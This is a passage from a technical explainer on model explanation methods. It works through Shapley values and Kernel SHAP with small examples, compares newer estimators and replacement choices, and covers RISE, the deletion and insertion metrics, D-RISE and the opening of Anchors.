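LIME's attribution for each symptom in the sickness score ranged from −2.86 to +0.92, depending on the kernel width. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of surrogate but has no kernel width to set. Lundberg and Lee derived its sample weights from conditions they thought an attribution should meet. The resulting attributions are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

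### Averaging over every order

If all components are removed from the input and then restored one at a time, restoring each one changes the output by an amount that depends on which others are already present. A component's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of restoration.

The sickness score has two symptoms and so only two orders:

| Order | Change when fever arrives | Change when cough arrives |
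|---|---|---|
| Fever first | +5 | −3 |
| Cough first | −3 | +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The attributions add up to 2, which is the difference between this patient's score and the score of someone with no symptoms. Removing one symptom at a time gave −3 for each because it measured only the effect of adding that symptom last. Averaging over orders also handles duplicated evidence. In the "1 OR 1" example, where one-at-a-time removal gave both values zero, whichever value is added first gets all the credit, so each averages ½.

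For the general formula, let v(S) be fₓ(z) for the mask z that keeps exactly the components in the set S. Researchers call v the value function. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is the change when i joins S. The first is the fraction of the d! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

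Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of giving each component a number that has three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The attributions, plus the output with everything removed, add up to the model's output for the original input. LIME doesn't guarantee this. With a kernel width of 1, its surrogate gave the patient a score of 2.58 instead of 2.
- **Missingness.** A component that is absent from the original input gets zero.
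- **Consistency.** Suppose a developer changes the model so that a component's effect grows or stays the same, whatever else is present. Then its attribution must not fall.

The proof builds on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. It is a strong argument for Shapley values if you want a number for each component and accept the three properties. But it applies only once the value function v is fixed, and v depends on what the analyst puts in place of removed components.

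Attributions that satisfy these properties can also be uninformative. Suppose the patient with both symptoms scored 0 instead of 2. Each symptom would then raise the score by 5 if it were added first and lower it by 5 if it were added second, so both would get an attribution of 0. Amoukou and Brunel point out this kind of cancellation. They also see no strong reason to average over every subset, since some subsets predict poorly and may only add noise.

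### The same numbers from a regression

Kernel SHAP gets Shapley values by fitting LIME's linear surrogate with different sample weights. For a mask that keeps k of the d components, the weight is

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k components. The formula gives an infinite weight when k is 0 or d. In practice this means that the surrogate must exactly match the model on the original input and on the input with everything removed. There is no penalty for complexity.

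For the sickness score, the first constraint sets the intercept to 0, and the second requires the two attributions to add up to 2. The two remaining masks keep one symptom each and have a weight of ½. The regression therefore minimises

½(5 − φ_fever)² + ½(5 − φ_cough)², subject to φ_fever + φ_cough = 2

and the solution is +1 for each, as before. The fitted surrogate gives a patient with one symptom a score of 1, when the model gives 5. So Kernel SHAP's surrogate can be a poor imitation of the model even when its attributions are exactly right as Shapley values.

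LIME gives a mask less weight the more of the input it removes, whereas the Shapley kernel is symmetric. With ten components, a mask that keeps one has the same weight as a mask that keeps nine (0.1), while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Kernel SHAP is local in the sense that it explains one prediction, but it doesn't describe the model's behaviour near the input, because it weights nearly empty inputs as heavily as nearly complete ones.

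### Whether people divide credit this way

Lundberg and Lee tested their method against people's intuitions, assuming that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assign credit for an outcome. Thirty people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 divided a profit among three men whose earnings depended on their highest individual quiz score. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earned $5.

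In the quiz, removing the first man would lower the profit from $5 to $4, and removing either of the others would not change it, so removing one man at a time would credit them with $1, $0 and $0. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer with those of SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP.

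This is decent evidence that people find Shapley values a natural way to share credit, but weak evidence that the values are good explanations. Asking people to divide credit for a total already suggests that the shares should add up to it, the first of the three properties. The sickness example is also symmetric, so anyone who splits 2 evenly will agree with SHAP. The quiz is the better test, but it is still one tiny example that participants fully understood, whereas people who need an explanation of a black box don't understand it. The study also didn't measure whether SHAP helped anyone predict or correct a model.

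### Estimating the values from a sample

Computing exact Shapley values generally requires running the model on all 2^d masks. There are shortcuts for linear models and decision trees, but not for neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) divides the masks into groups and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a component's effect within each group. Splitting the groups further narrows the bounds until they meet at the exact value. This method handles many more components than checking every mask, but it can still take exponential time, and it needs the network's weights, so someone who can only query the model has to estimate the Shapley values.

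Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled some of the orders, so each query helped to estimate at most two attributions. Kernel SHAP instead fits its regression to a sample of masks, which lets every query contribute to every attribution. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using three out of a hundred, Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries for the same accuracy.

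In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) improved the choice of masks by using leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of data matters to a regression. They proved that, in this regression, a mask's score depends only on how many components it keeps, and that sampling by the score takes two steps: pick a number from 1 to d − 1 at random, then pick a random mask that keeps that many components. Kernel SHAP more often picks masks that keep very few or nearly all components. With ten components, it draws masks that keep one component 2.8 times as often as masks that keep five.

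Leverage SHAP guarantees a given accuracy with a number of queries that grows roughly as d log d, only slightly faster than the number of components, d. The guarantee applies to how well the surrogate fits. The error in the Shapley values also depends on how close the model is to a sum of separate effects, so the guarantee is weakest when components interact strongly.

Musco and Witter compared Leverage SHAP with Kernel SHAP on eight datasets, using tree models so that they could compute the true Shapley values. Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the public software. On a dataset about communities, with ten queries per feature, the average squared error relative to the true values was 0.118 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP.

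Much of the gap between the basic and optimised versions comes from paired sampling. Whenever the method queries a mask, it also queries the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the components the first one removed. In Musco and Witter's experiments on sample size, pairing cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting. The gain from pairing is larger than the gain from leverage scores, and for years nobody could fully explain it.

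### Why half of the model's behaviour drops out

The explanation is that Shapley values ignore part of the value function. Write S′ for the components outside S. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(S′)] / 2

v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(S′)] / 2

The odd part changes sign when you swap a mask for its opposite, and the even part stays the same. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that the even part has no effect on any Shapley value. If you rearrange the formula for φᵢ so that each v(S) appears once, the sets that contain i have positive weights and the others have negative weights. If S contains i, then S′ doesn't, and their weights are equal in size. Each pair therefore contributes a multiple of v(S) − v(S′), and the even part cancels because it is the same for both sets.

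The sickness score shows how much can disappear:

| Symptoms present | Score | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| Fever only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cough only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The odd part is a simple sum in which each symptom adds 1. The interaction between the symptoms is entirely in the even part, which doesn't affect the attributions. If the score for a single symptom were 500 instead of 5, each attribution would still be +1. This makes the values easier to estimate, but a user who sees "+1, +1" cannot tell that the model scores one symptom as much worse than two.

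Paired sampling works because it makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, so errors in fitting the even part can't affect the answer. It isn't always worthwhile, because each pair uses two queries. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) shows that, for a related estimator, pairing reduces error if the outputs for opposite masks have a positive product on average. This is always true when a model's outputs are all positive, but pairing may not help when outputs take both signs.

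### Surrogates with interactions

A linear surrogate can't represent interactions, so random sampling of masks turns them into noise. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add terms for groups of components, each of which counts only when the whole group is present. For the sickness score, the surrogate would be

5 · fever + 5 · cough − 8 · fever · cough

which is correct for all four patients. To get Shapley values from such a formula, you divide each interaction equally among its members. Each symptom gets 5 − 8/2 = +1.

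The difficulty is that the regression needs more queries than terms, and 100 components give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a surrogate that includes every pair. People who used paired sampling were therefore already getting the benefit of pairwise terms without fitting any.

OddSHAP, the method from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, fits only the odd part of the value function. It rewrites the function using terms that each equal +1 when an even number of a group's members are present and −1 when an odd number are. Terms for groups of one, three or five components are odd functions, and the method discards the rest. Too many terms still remain to fit, so OddSHAP first trains decision trees on the sampled outputs to find the most important groups. It then runs the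 regression on those groups' terms, using about ten queries per term.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other estimators, using 74 to 115 queries per feature. The table shows the mean squared error of three of the ten as a multiple of OddSHAP's, so a value above 1 means OddSHAP had the lower error. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and then corrects for the trees' errors.

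| Task | Features | Sampling orders | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (neural network) | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| House prices | 15 | 10,000 | 670 | 25 |
| Photographs (neural network) | 16 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cancer | 30 | 26 | 8 | 71 |
| Synthetic, IL60 | 60 | 81 | 16 | 6 |
| Synthetic, CG60 | 60 | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| Health survey | 79 | 60 | 11 | 4 |
| Crime | 101 | 21 | 6 | 4 |

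OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, and was the most accurate on all four tasks with 60 or more features. But the six tasks where it had large gains all used tree models, whose interactions are probably easier for OddSHAP's own trees to find. RegressionMSR was slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks. Another method, which assumes that no interaction involves five or more features, beat OddSHAP on the cancer data but did badly on both neural networks.

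It is not yet settled which estimator is best. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that the error of many such estimators depends mainly on how they draw masks and which surrogate they use. Their estimator, EASE, uses a first batch of queries to choose both, and they report lower errors than existing methods for the same number of queries. For most users, paired sampling is a good default, and a surrogate with interactions is worth considering if they can run dozens of queries per feature.

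### What to put in place of a removed feature

Better estimators get closer to the Shapley values of a given value function, but the choice of value function can matter much more. In the sickness example, background data changed the result of removing one symptom at a time, and they change the Shapley values too. Suppose a fraction p of the background patients have a fever and, independently, the same fraction have a cough. Each symptom's attribution becomes (1 − p)(1 − 4p):

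| Background patients with each symptom | Average background score | Attribution of each symptom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 |
| 10% | 0.92 | +0.54 |
| 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | −0.50 |

These answers are all correct, because each explains the difference between this patient and a different average patient. But as in LIME, a setting can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution, though in Kernel SHAP that setting is the background data rather than the kernel width.

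Correlated features raise a harder problem, because the two ways of averaging over background data can then disagree. Marginal replacement draws from all the data, and conditional replacement only from inputs that match the features that remain. In symbols, where X is a random input and x_S is the part of the explained input that stays,

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

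Take a model f = x₁ that ignores its second feature, x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both average 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values (x₁, x₂)** | **(1, 0)** | **(½, ½)** |

The disagreement comes from the third row. Marginal replacement keeps x₂ = 1 and draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. Conditional replacement draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ = 1, and in those cases x₁ is always 1.

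Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement, but in practice their Kernel SHAP algorithm assumes that features are independent and uses marginal replacement. For this model, the definition gives (½, ½) and Kernel SHAP gives (1, 0).

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum defended the algorithm in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020). They argued that explaining a model is a matter of cause and effect, and that the relevant causes are the numbers entered into it. Changing the entry for x₂ doesn't change the entry for x₁, however closely the two are related outside the model. Marginal replacement describes the effect of such a change. Conditional replacement gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses, which is hard to defend as an account of how the model works.

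Critics object that marginal replacement queries the model on impossible inputs. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland warned in 2019 that Kernel SHAP's independence assumption can produce very misleading explanations, and proposed ways to estimate the conditional version. Christopher Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2021), added that marginal replacement can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. For example, if a lender's model relies heavily on postcode but doesn't use ethnicity, marginal replacement gives ethnicity zero credit. Conditional replacement gives it some credit if ethnicity predicts postcode.

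Covert and colleagues make a more theoretical argument, treating v(S) as the prediction of someone who knows only the features in S. They argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the axioms of probability. In the example, the model outputs 1 for everyone with x₂ = 1, so a person who knows that x₂ = 1 would be wrong to expect an output of 0.

That argument is right about what a partly informed person should expect, but it doesn't show that an explanation should report that expectation. Janzing and colleagues would say that it concerns a different question. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and the average of the two agree on every input that can occur. Conditional replacement gives all three the explanation (½, ½). Marginal replacement gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) respectively, so it distinguishes them, but only by their behaviour on inputs that never occur.

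*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Hugh Chen and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs the marginal version because it shows which entries the model responds to. A biologist using a model to look for genes involved in a disease cares more about the data than the model, and may prefer to spread credit across genes that carry the same information.

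This seems the right way to settle it, and it makes marginal replacement the better default for explaining a black box. Marginal replacement also doesn't require estimating how the features depend on each other, so errors in such estimates can't enter the explanation. But when features are strongly correlated, users should check whether the altered inputs are realistic, since the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs may be arbitrary.

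### Irrelevant features with large values

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to Shapley values even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped.

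The main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. In the input being explained, all four features are 0, and the prediction is 0. As long as features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, the prediction is 0 whatever feature 1 is, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Changing any one of the other three flips the prediction. Yet feature 1 has the largest absolute Shapley value of the four.

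A simpler model with the same property shows how this happens. Suppose a bank flags a payment (output 1) if the recipient is not on an approved list and the payment has at least one of three warning signs. Consider a payment with no warning signs to an unlisted recipient, which the model doesn't flag. The list is irrelevant here, because a payment without warning signs never gets flagged. If each of the four features is equally likely to be present or absent in the background data, the Shapley values are:

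| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient not on the list | No | +0.27 |
| First warning sign absent | Yes | −0.23 |
| Second warning sign absent | Yes | −0.23 |
| Third warning sign absent | Yes | −0.23 |

The actual payment has no warning signs, so the recipient's status gets its credit from other payments. The Shapley value averages over situations in which some of the warning signs are still unknown, and in those situations, learning that the recipient is unlisted makes a flag more likely.

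Such reversals aren't limited to one tree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a general method for constructing classifiers in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts these reversals and finds them in both exact Shapley values and SHAP's estimates.

Amoukou and Brunel reach a similar conclusion from the two-part model they used against LIME. When feature 6 is negative, that model ignores features 3 and 4, but those features can still get nonzero Shapley values. These values are proportional to the probability that feature 6 is positive, so the credit again comes from other inputs.

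A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to divide the difference between a prediction and an average prediction, not to measure relevance in this sense, and that an unlisted recipient does make a flag more likely on average. Because the values are signed, a careful reader of the table would conclude that the recipient's status pushed towards a flag and the absent warning signs outweighed it, which is a fair description of the model. The definition of relevance has weaknesses too. It requires a guarantee over every possible input, including absurd ones, and a minimal sufficient set for a large neural network might contain most of the input.

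This reply works for readers who know what SHAP values mean. But people commonly rank features by the absolute size of their values and read the top ones as the reasons for the decision. The examples show that this reading can be wrong even in very small models, and better sampling will not fix it.

The proposed corrections change the question. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the value function and keep Shapley's formula. One alternative is to set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the payment example, the recipient's status then gets 0 and each absent warning sign gets ⅓. This matches the definition of relevance, but the values no longer say which way a feature pushed or by how much. Checking sufficiency also means proving something about every possible input, which usually requires access to the model's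 internals. (Anchors uses sampling to estimate a weaker version of sufficiency.)

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same features matter and measures each feature's importance within the group. In the two-part model, inputs with a negative feature 6 would ideally form their own group, where features 3 and 4 have no effect. To measure a feature's importance, R-LOCO trains a new model without that feature and checks how much worse the new model predicts. This requires training data with known outcomes as well as queries to the original model.

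## RISE: random parts of an image hidden

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) scores pixels by averaging the model's outputs on altered images, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a surrogate to the outputs on altered inputs. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times, and a pixel's score is the average output over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used RISE on a photograph of several sheep in which a classifier had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" was brightest over the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

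### The average behind each pixel

Let z be a random mask over the pixels. The score of pixel i is

Sᵢ = E[ fₓ(z) | zᵢ = 1 ]

You could estimate this by throwing away every mask that hides pixel i and averaging the outputs for the rest. Multiplying each output by zᵢ does the same job for all pixels at once, because the terms with zᵢ = 0 drop out:

Sᵢ = E[ fₓ(z) · zᵢ ] / P(zᵢ = 1) ≈ (1 / pN) Σ fₓ(z) · zᵢ

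The sum runs over N sampled masks, and p is the probability that a pixel stays visible. The finished map is therefore a sum of the masks weighted by the model's outputs.

The formula divides by pN, the expected number of masks that keep the pixel, rather than the actual number. A pixel that happens to be visible slightly more often therefore gets a slightly higher score, even if it doesn't affect the model's output. This is one source of the background speckle that Petsiuk and colleagues found in some of their maps.

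### How RISE makes its masks

Hiding each pixel independently would be simpler, but it has two problems. The result looks like static, and small scattered changes can swing a classifier's score for no good reason. There are also 2^50,176 possible masks for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so a few thousand samples would say little about any one pixel. RISE makes its masks in three steps instead:

1. Draw a small grid, 7 by 7 in the original experiments, and keep each cell with probability ½. This cuts the number of possible grids to 2^49, and neighbouring pixels now mostly appear or disappear together.
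2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by smooth interpolation. The masks then have no sharp edges for the classifier to mistake for objects, and the final map is smooth too. Pixels near a boundary end up dimmed rather than hidden, so mask values can lie between 0 and 1.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position. Without this shift, the cell boundaries would fall in the same places every time and the map could show nothing finer than the grid.

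RISE's grid ignores the image's content, unlike LIME's superpixels, which follow the outlines in a picture. The grid avoids errors from bad segmentation, but its single cell size has to suit every object, and Petsiuk and colleagues noticed more noise when objects varied in size.

### Why the score is not a contribution

In the sickness example, suppose RISE keeps each symptom half the time. When it keeps fever, the score is 2 or 5 depending on the cough, so fever gets the average, 3.5. Cough also gets 3.5. The mean over all four masks is 3.

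The two RISE scores of 3.5 add up to 7, so they are not shares of the patient's score of 2. If the patient record had a third entry that the model ignored, such as shoe size, RISE would give it 3, the overall mean. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to that mean. A pixel that counts against a class still gets a positive score, but one below the mean.

Subtracting the mean leaves 0.5 for each symptom, half of what LIME gives with a very wide kernel. If RISE keeps half the components, this ratio is the same for any model, so the two methods rank the components in the same order.

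The probability p matters as much as the kernel width did for LIME. If RISE kept each symptom 90% of the time, it would give each one a value of 2.3, below the overall mean of 2.52, so both would appear to lower the model's score. They appear to raise it only when p is below 0.625.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two measures of whether a map is right, which other researchers have used widely since.

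**Deletion** removes pixels from the highest to the lowest importance score on the map and records the class probability after each step. It measures the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower area is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability drop early. Suppose an image has four patches and the probability of "goldfish" starts at 0.9. If a map ranks the fish first, the probability might go 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, an area of about 0.21. If it ranks the fish last, the sequence might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0, an area of about 0.69.

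**Insertion** starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. Higher is better.

The two measures use different replacement values. Insertion restores pixels onto a blurred canvas, because restoring them onto a plain one can create edges that resemble an object. An oval region, for example, might look like a balloon. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant value, because blurring a small region has little effect when a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surrounding pixels.

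### Results in 2018 and since

The 2018 experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE did best on both measures. Grad-CAM, a competing method, combines a network's internal feature maps with gradients, so it isn't model-agnostic.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
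| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding grey window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE used more queries than LIME, with 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16 against LIME's 1,000 samples. Its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 is also barely larger than the variation between RISE's reruns, though the insertion results are more convincing.

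Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) compared RISE with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images in *Making Sense of Dependence*. RISE had the best insertion score on all four networks they tested. Their own query-based method beat RISE on deletion on every network and ran about eight times faster. They suggest that insertion favours spread-out maps, such as RISE's, because these bring in useful secondary evidence early, while deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply.

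*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, including several vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. RISE had the best average rank for stability under small changes to the image, while LIME was among the least stable methods. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection*, a 2025 review, therefore generalizes too broadly when it describes perturbation methods as less robust.

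A nearly flat map can be stable more easily, however, and RISE's maps were the most diffuse on every model. They were also mediocre at locating objects. The researchers checked whether each map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, which a random pixel does about 61% of the time. RISE's did so 68% to 92% of the time, and on ResNet50 it tied for last. RISE took 0.67 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

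The other study did use deletion and insertion. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared RISE with a method suited to each model's architecture. That was Grad-CAM for three models and Attention Rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, for ViT-Tiny. One dataset contains maps of faults on semiconductor wafers. The other, MVTec AD, contains photographs of products and materials, some with defects. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better:

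| Model | Wafers, matched method | Wafers, RISE | MVTec AD, matched method | MVTec AD, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

RISE clearly wins on the wafers but does much worse than Grad-CAM on the photographs, even with finer masks. It lost on deletion for three models but won on insertion for two of them. RISE is therefore competitive, but not necessarily the most accurate choice for a new dataset.

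Part of the difference may come from what a hidden pixel looks like. On a wafer map, zero already means that nothing is there. A grey hole in a photograph of carpet might itself look like a defect. If so, the model would keep classifying the image as defective almost regardless of which parts RISE hid.

### What to put in place of a pixel

RISE hides pixels by multiplying them by zero. Zero is black in a raw image, but most classifiers receive images with the dataset's average colour subtracted, which makes zero a mid-grey. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) discusses two alternatives, random noise and blurring. Random noise destroys patterns across larger regions but can push the image outside the training distribution, the range of images the model learned from. Blurring may leave too much of the original information.

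Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much each filling leaves behind. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and asked a classifier to name the bird:

| What fills the bird's outline | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
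| Background from a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A classifier can fail because the bird is gone or because the picture has become bizarre, and this test doesn't distinguish between these causes. The low figure for noise therefore doesn't show that noise is the best filling.

Hiding parts of an image often produces a bizarre picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with grey superpixels on 200 photographs, the classifier's top answer for about a fifth of the altered images was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). In one photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39, while greying out the background and leaving the car in view lowered it to 0.003. Filling with grey could therefore make the background seem more important than the car.

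The choice of filling changes the map in less extreme cases too. When a patch slid across 1,000 photographs, covering areas outside the box around the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average with grey filling and 0.04 with generated filling. Grey filling therefore tends to produce a larger blob around the object than generated filling does.

RISE's masks have soft edges, so its images probably look less like a jigsaw with missing pieces than LIME's do, but each mask still hides about half of the picture. If the model recognises almost nothing in images masked this heavily, the whole saliency map depends on the few masks that happen to leave the object recognisable.

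### Tests with the same flaw

The deletion test also replaces pixels with grey, so it has the same problem. A map of the freight car made with grey masking might rank the background first. Greying out the background would then make the probability collapse, and the map would get an excellent score. A map that correctly ranked the car first could score worse. The method and the test agree because they mask pixels in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the model treats normal photographs.

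This shared masking is a reason to discount RISE's deletion scores, including its large win on the wafers, but it doesn't guarantee a win. RISE had the same advantage on MVTec AD and lost. Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME with generated filling beat ordinary LIME on a deletion test that used constant filling, 0.117 to 0.136 (lower is better).

The ranking can still depend on what the deletion test replaces pixels with. When Jia and colleagues used blur instead of zeros on the wafer images, ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout fell from first to third among the four matched pairs, and its score worsened from 0.22 to 0.69. They didn't retest RISE with blur, which would have been the most informative check on its lead.

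Deletion can even give random maps good scores. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random masking in a deletion-style test and found that scattered pixels have an unfair advantage, because isolated grey dots disrupt a classifier more than one solid patch does, whatever information they cover. A speckled map can therefore score better than a map that marks the right object in one piece.

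### Replies and what they cost

Filling the hidden parts with a generative model is the most direct remedy, and is the image version of conditional replacement in tables. In Agarwal and Nguyen's tests, it made LIME's maps more consistent between reruns and slightly reduced the error in locating objects, from 28.1% to 26.6%. It requires a generative model trained on similar images, which may not exist for X-rays or wafer maps. At their speed of 0.2 seconds per filling, 8,000 RISE masks would take about 27 minutes. Their generator also did badly when it had to invent the background around an object, which is often necessary with RISE's masks.

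Another drawback is that the explanation describes the classifier and the generator together. When a patch covered part of the freight car, the generator redrew the missing part, so the patch got little credit. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, add that an image can look plausible to a person and still lie outside the training distribution.

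An alternative, RISE+, keeps the grey masks but multiplies the model's output for each masked image by an estimate of how normal that image looks, from 0 for a fully grey image to 1 for the original. A strange image therefore counts as if the model had given it a low score. The estimate requires a separate detector trained on the model's training data, and someone with only query access usually doesn't have that data.

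Developers can also include masked images in a model's training, so that grey regions become familiar. This addresses the cause, but only people who can train the model can do it, and the resulting explanation is of the new model, not the original. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues applied a related idea to testing explanations. Their test, ROAR, removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new model on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. This shows whether the pixels carried information a model could use, but the original model may have used something else.

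Tests that retrain the model have problems too. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the removed region strongly affects their results. For example, a model can still recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole. The paper's test, ROAD, corrects for this without retraining and needs up to 99% less computation.

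Vision transformers can process an incomplete set of patches, so hidden parts of an image can be left out instead of filled with a replacement value. Transformer Input Sampling, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes as an extension of RISE, does this by sampling patches inside the model. Unlike RISE, it is not model-agnostic.

The easiest precaution for someone who can only query the model is to repeat the explanation with a different fill for the hidden parts and distrust whatever changes. For deletion tests, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) offers another useful check, which is to score a random pixel order as well and measure how much better each method does.

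### D-RISE: the same masks with a different output

An object detector proposes many boxes instead of returning one score per class. Each box has class probabilities and sometimes an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapted RISE to detectors by keeping the same masks and changing the output under study.

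Their method, D-RISE, starts from the detection that needs explaining, for example a box labelled "skis". After each mask, it compares every box the detector now proposes with that target and multiplies three numbers:

- the overlap of the two boxes, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together
- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities
- the new box's objectness, if the detector reports it.

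Each box's overlap, class similarity and objectness are multiplied, so a box with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.36. A box in the wrong place therefore scores low even with a high-confidence label. The highest product among all the boxes replaces the class score in RISE's average.

An analyst can also study an object the detector missed, such as a backpack, by drawing a box around it and asking which parts of the image would have supported detecting it. In one such case the map highlighted the backpack's straps, so the detector had responded to relevant features but still failed to report the object. Gradient methods have no output to start from when the detector misses an object.

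The best evidence for D-RISE comes from a detector with a known fault. The researchers put a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in the training images, and the detector learned to rely on it. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector reported a hydrant in empty background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot.

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took 70 seconds per explanation for one detector and 170 seconds for another, though the same queries can be used to explain every detection in the image. Novello and colleagues later compared D-RISE with Kernel SHAP on a newer detector, and Kernel SHAP did slightly better on both deletion (0.070 vs. 0.074) and insertion (0.646 vs. 0.634). The valuable part of D-RISE is therefore probably its similarity score, which other query-based methods can use just as well.

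## Anchors: a rule that keeps the prediction

LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE give every component a number. Anchors instead finds a few components that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever happens to the others, and reports them as a rule. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tried the method on a neural network that predicts the sentiment of reviews. For "This movie is not bad", the rule was that a text containing "not" and "bad" gets a positive prediction.

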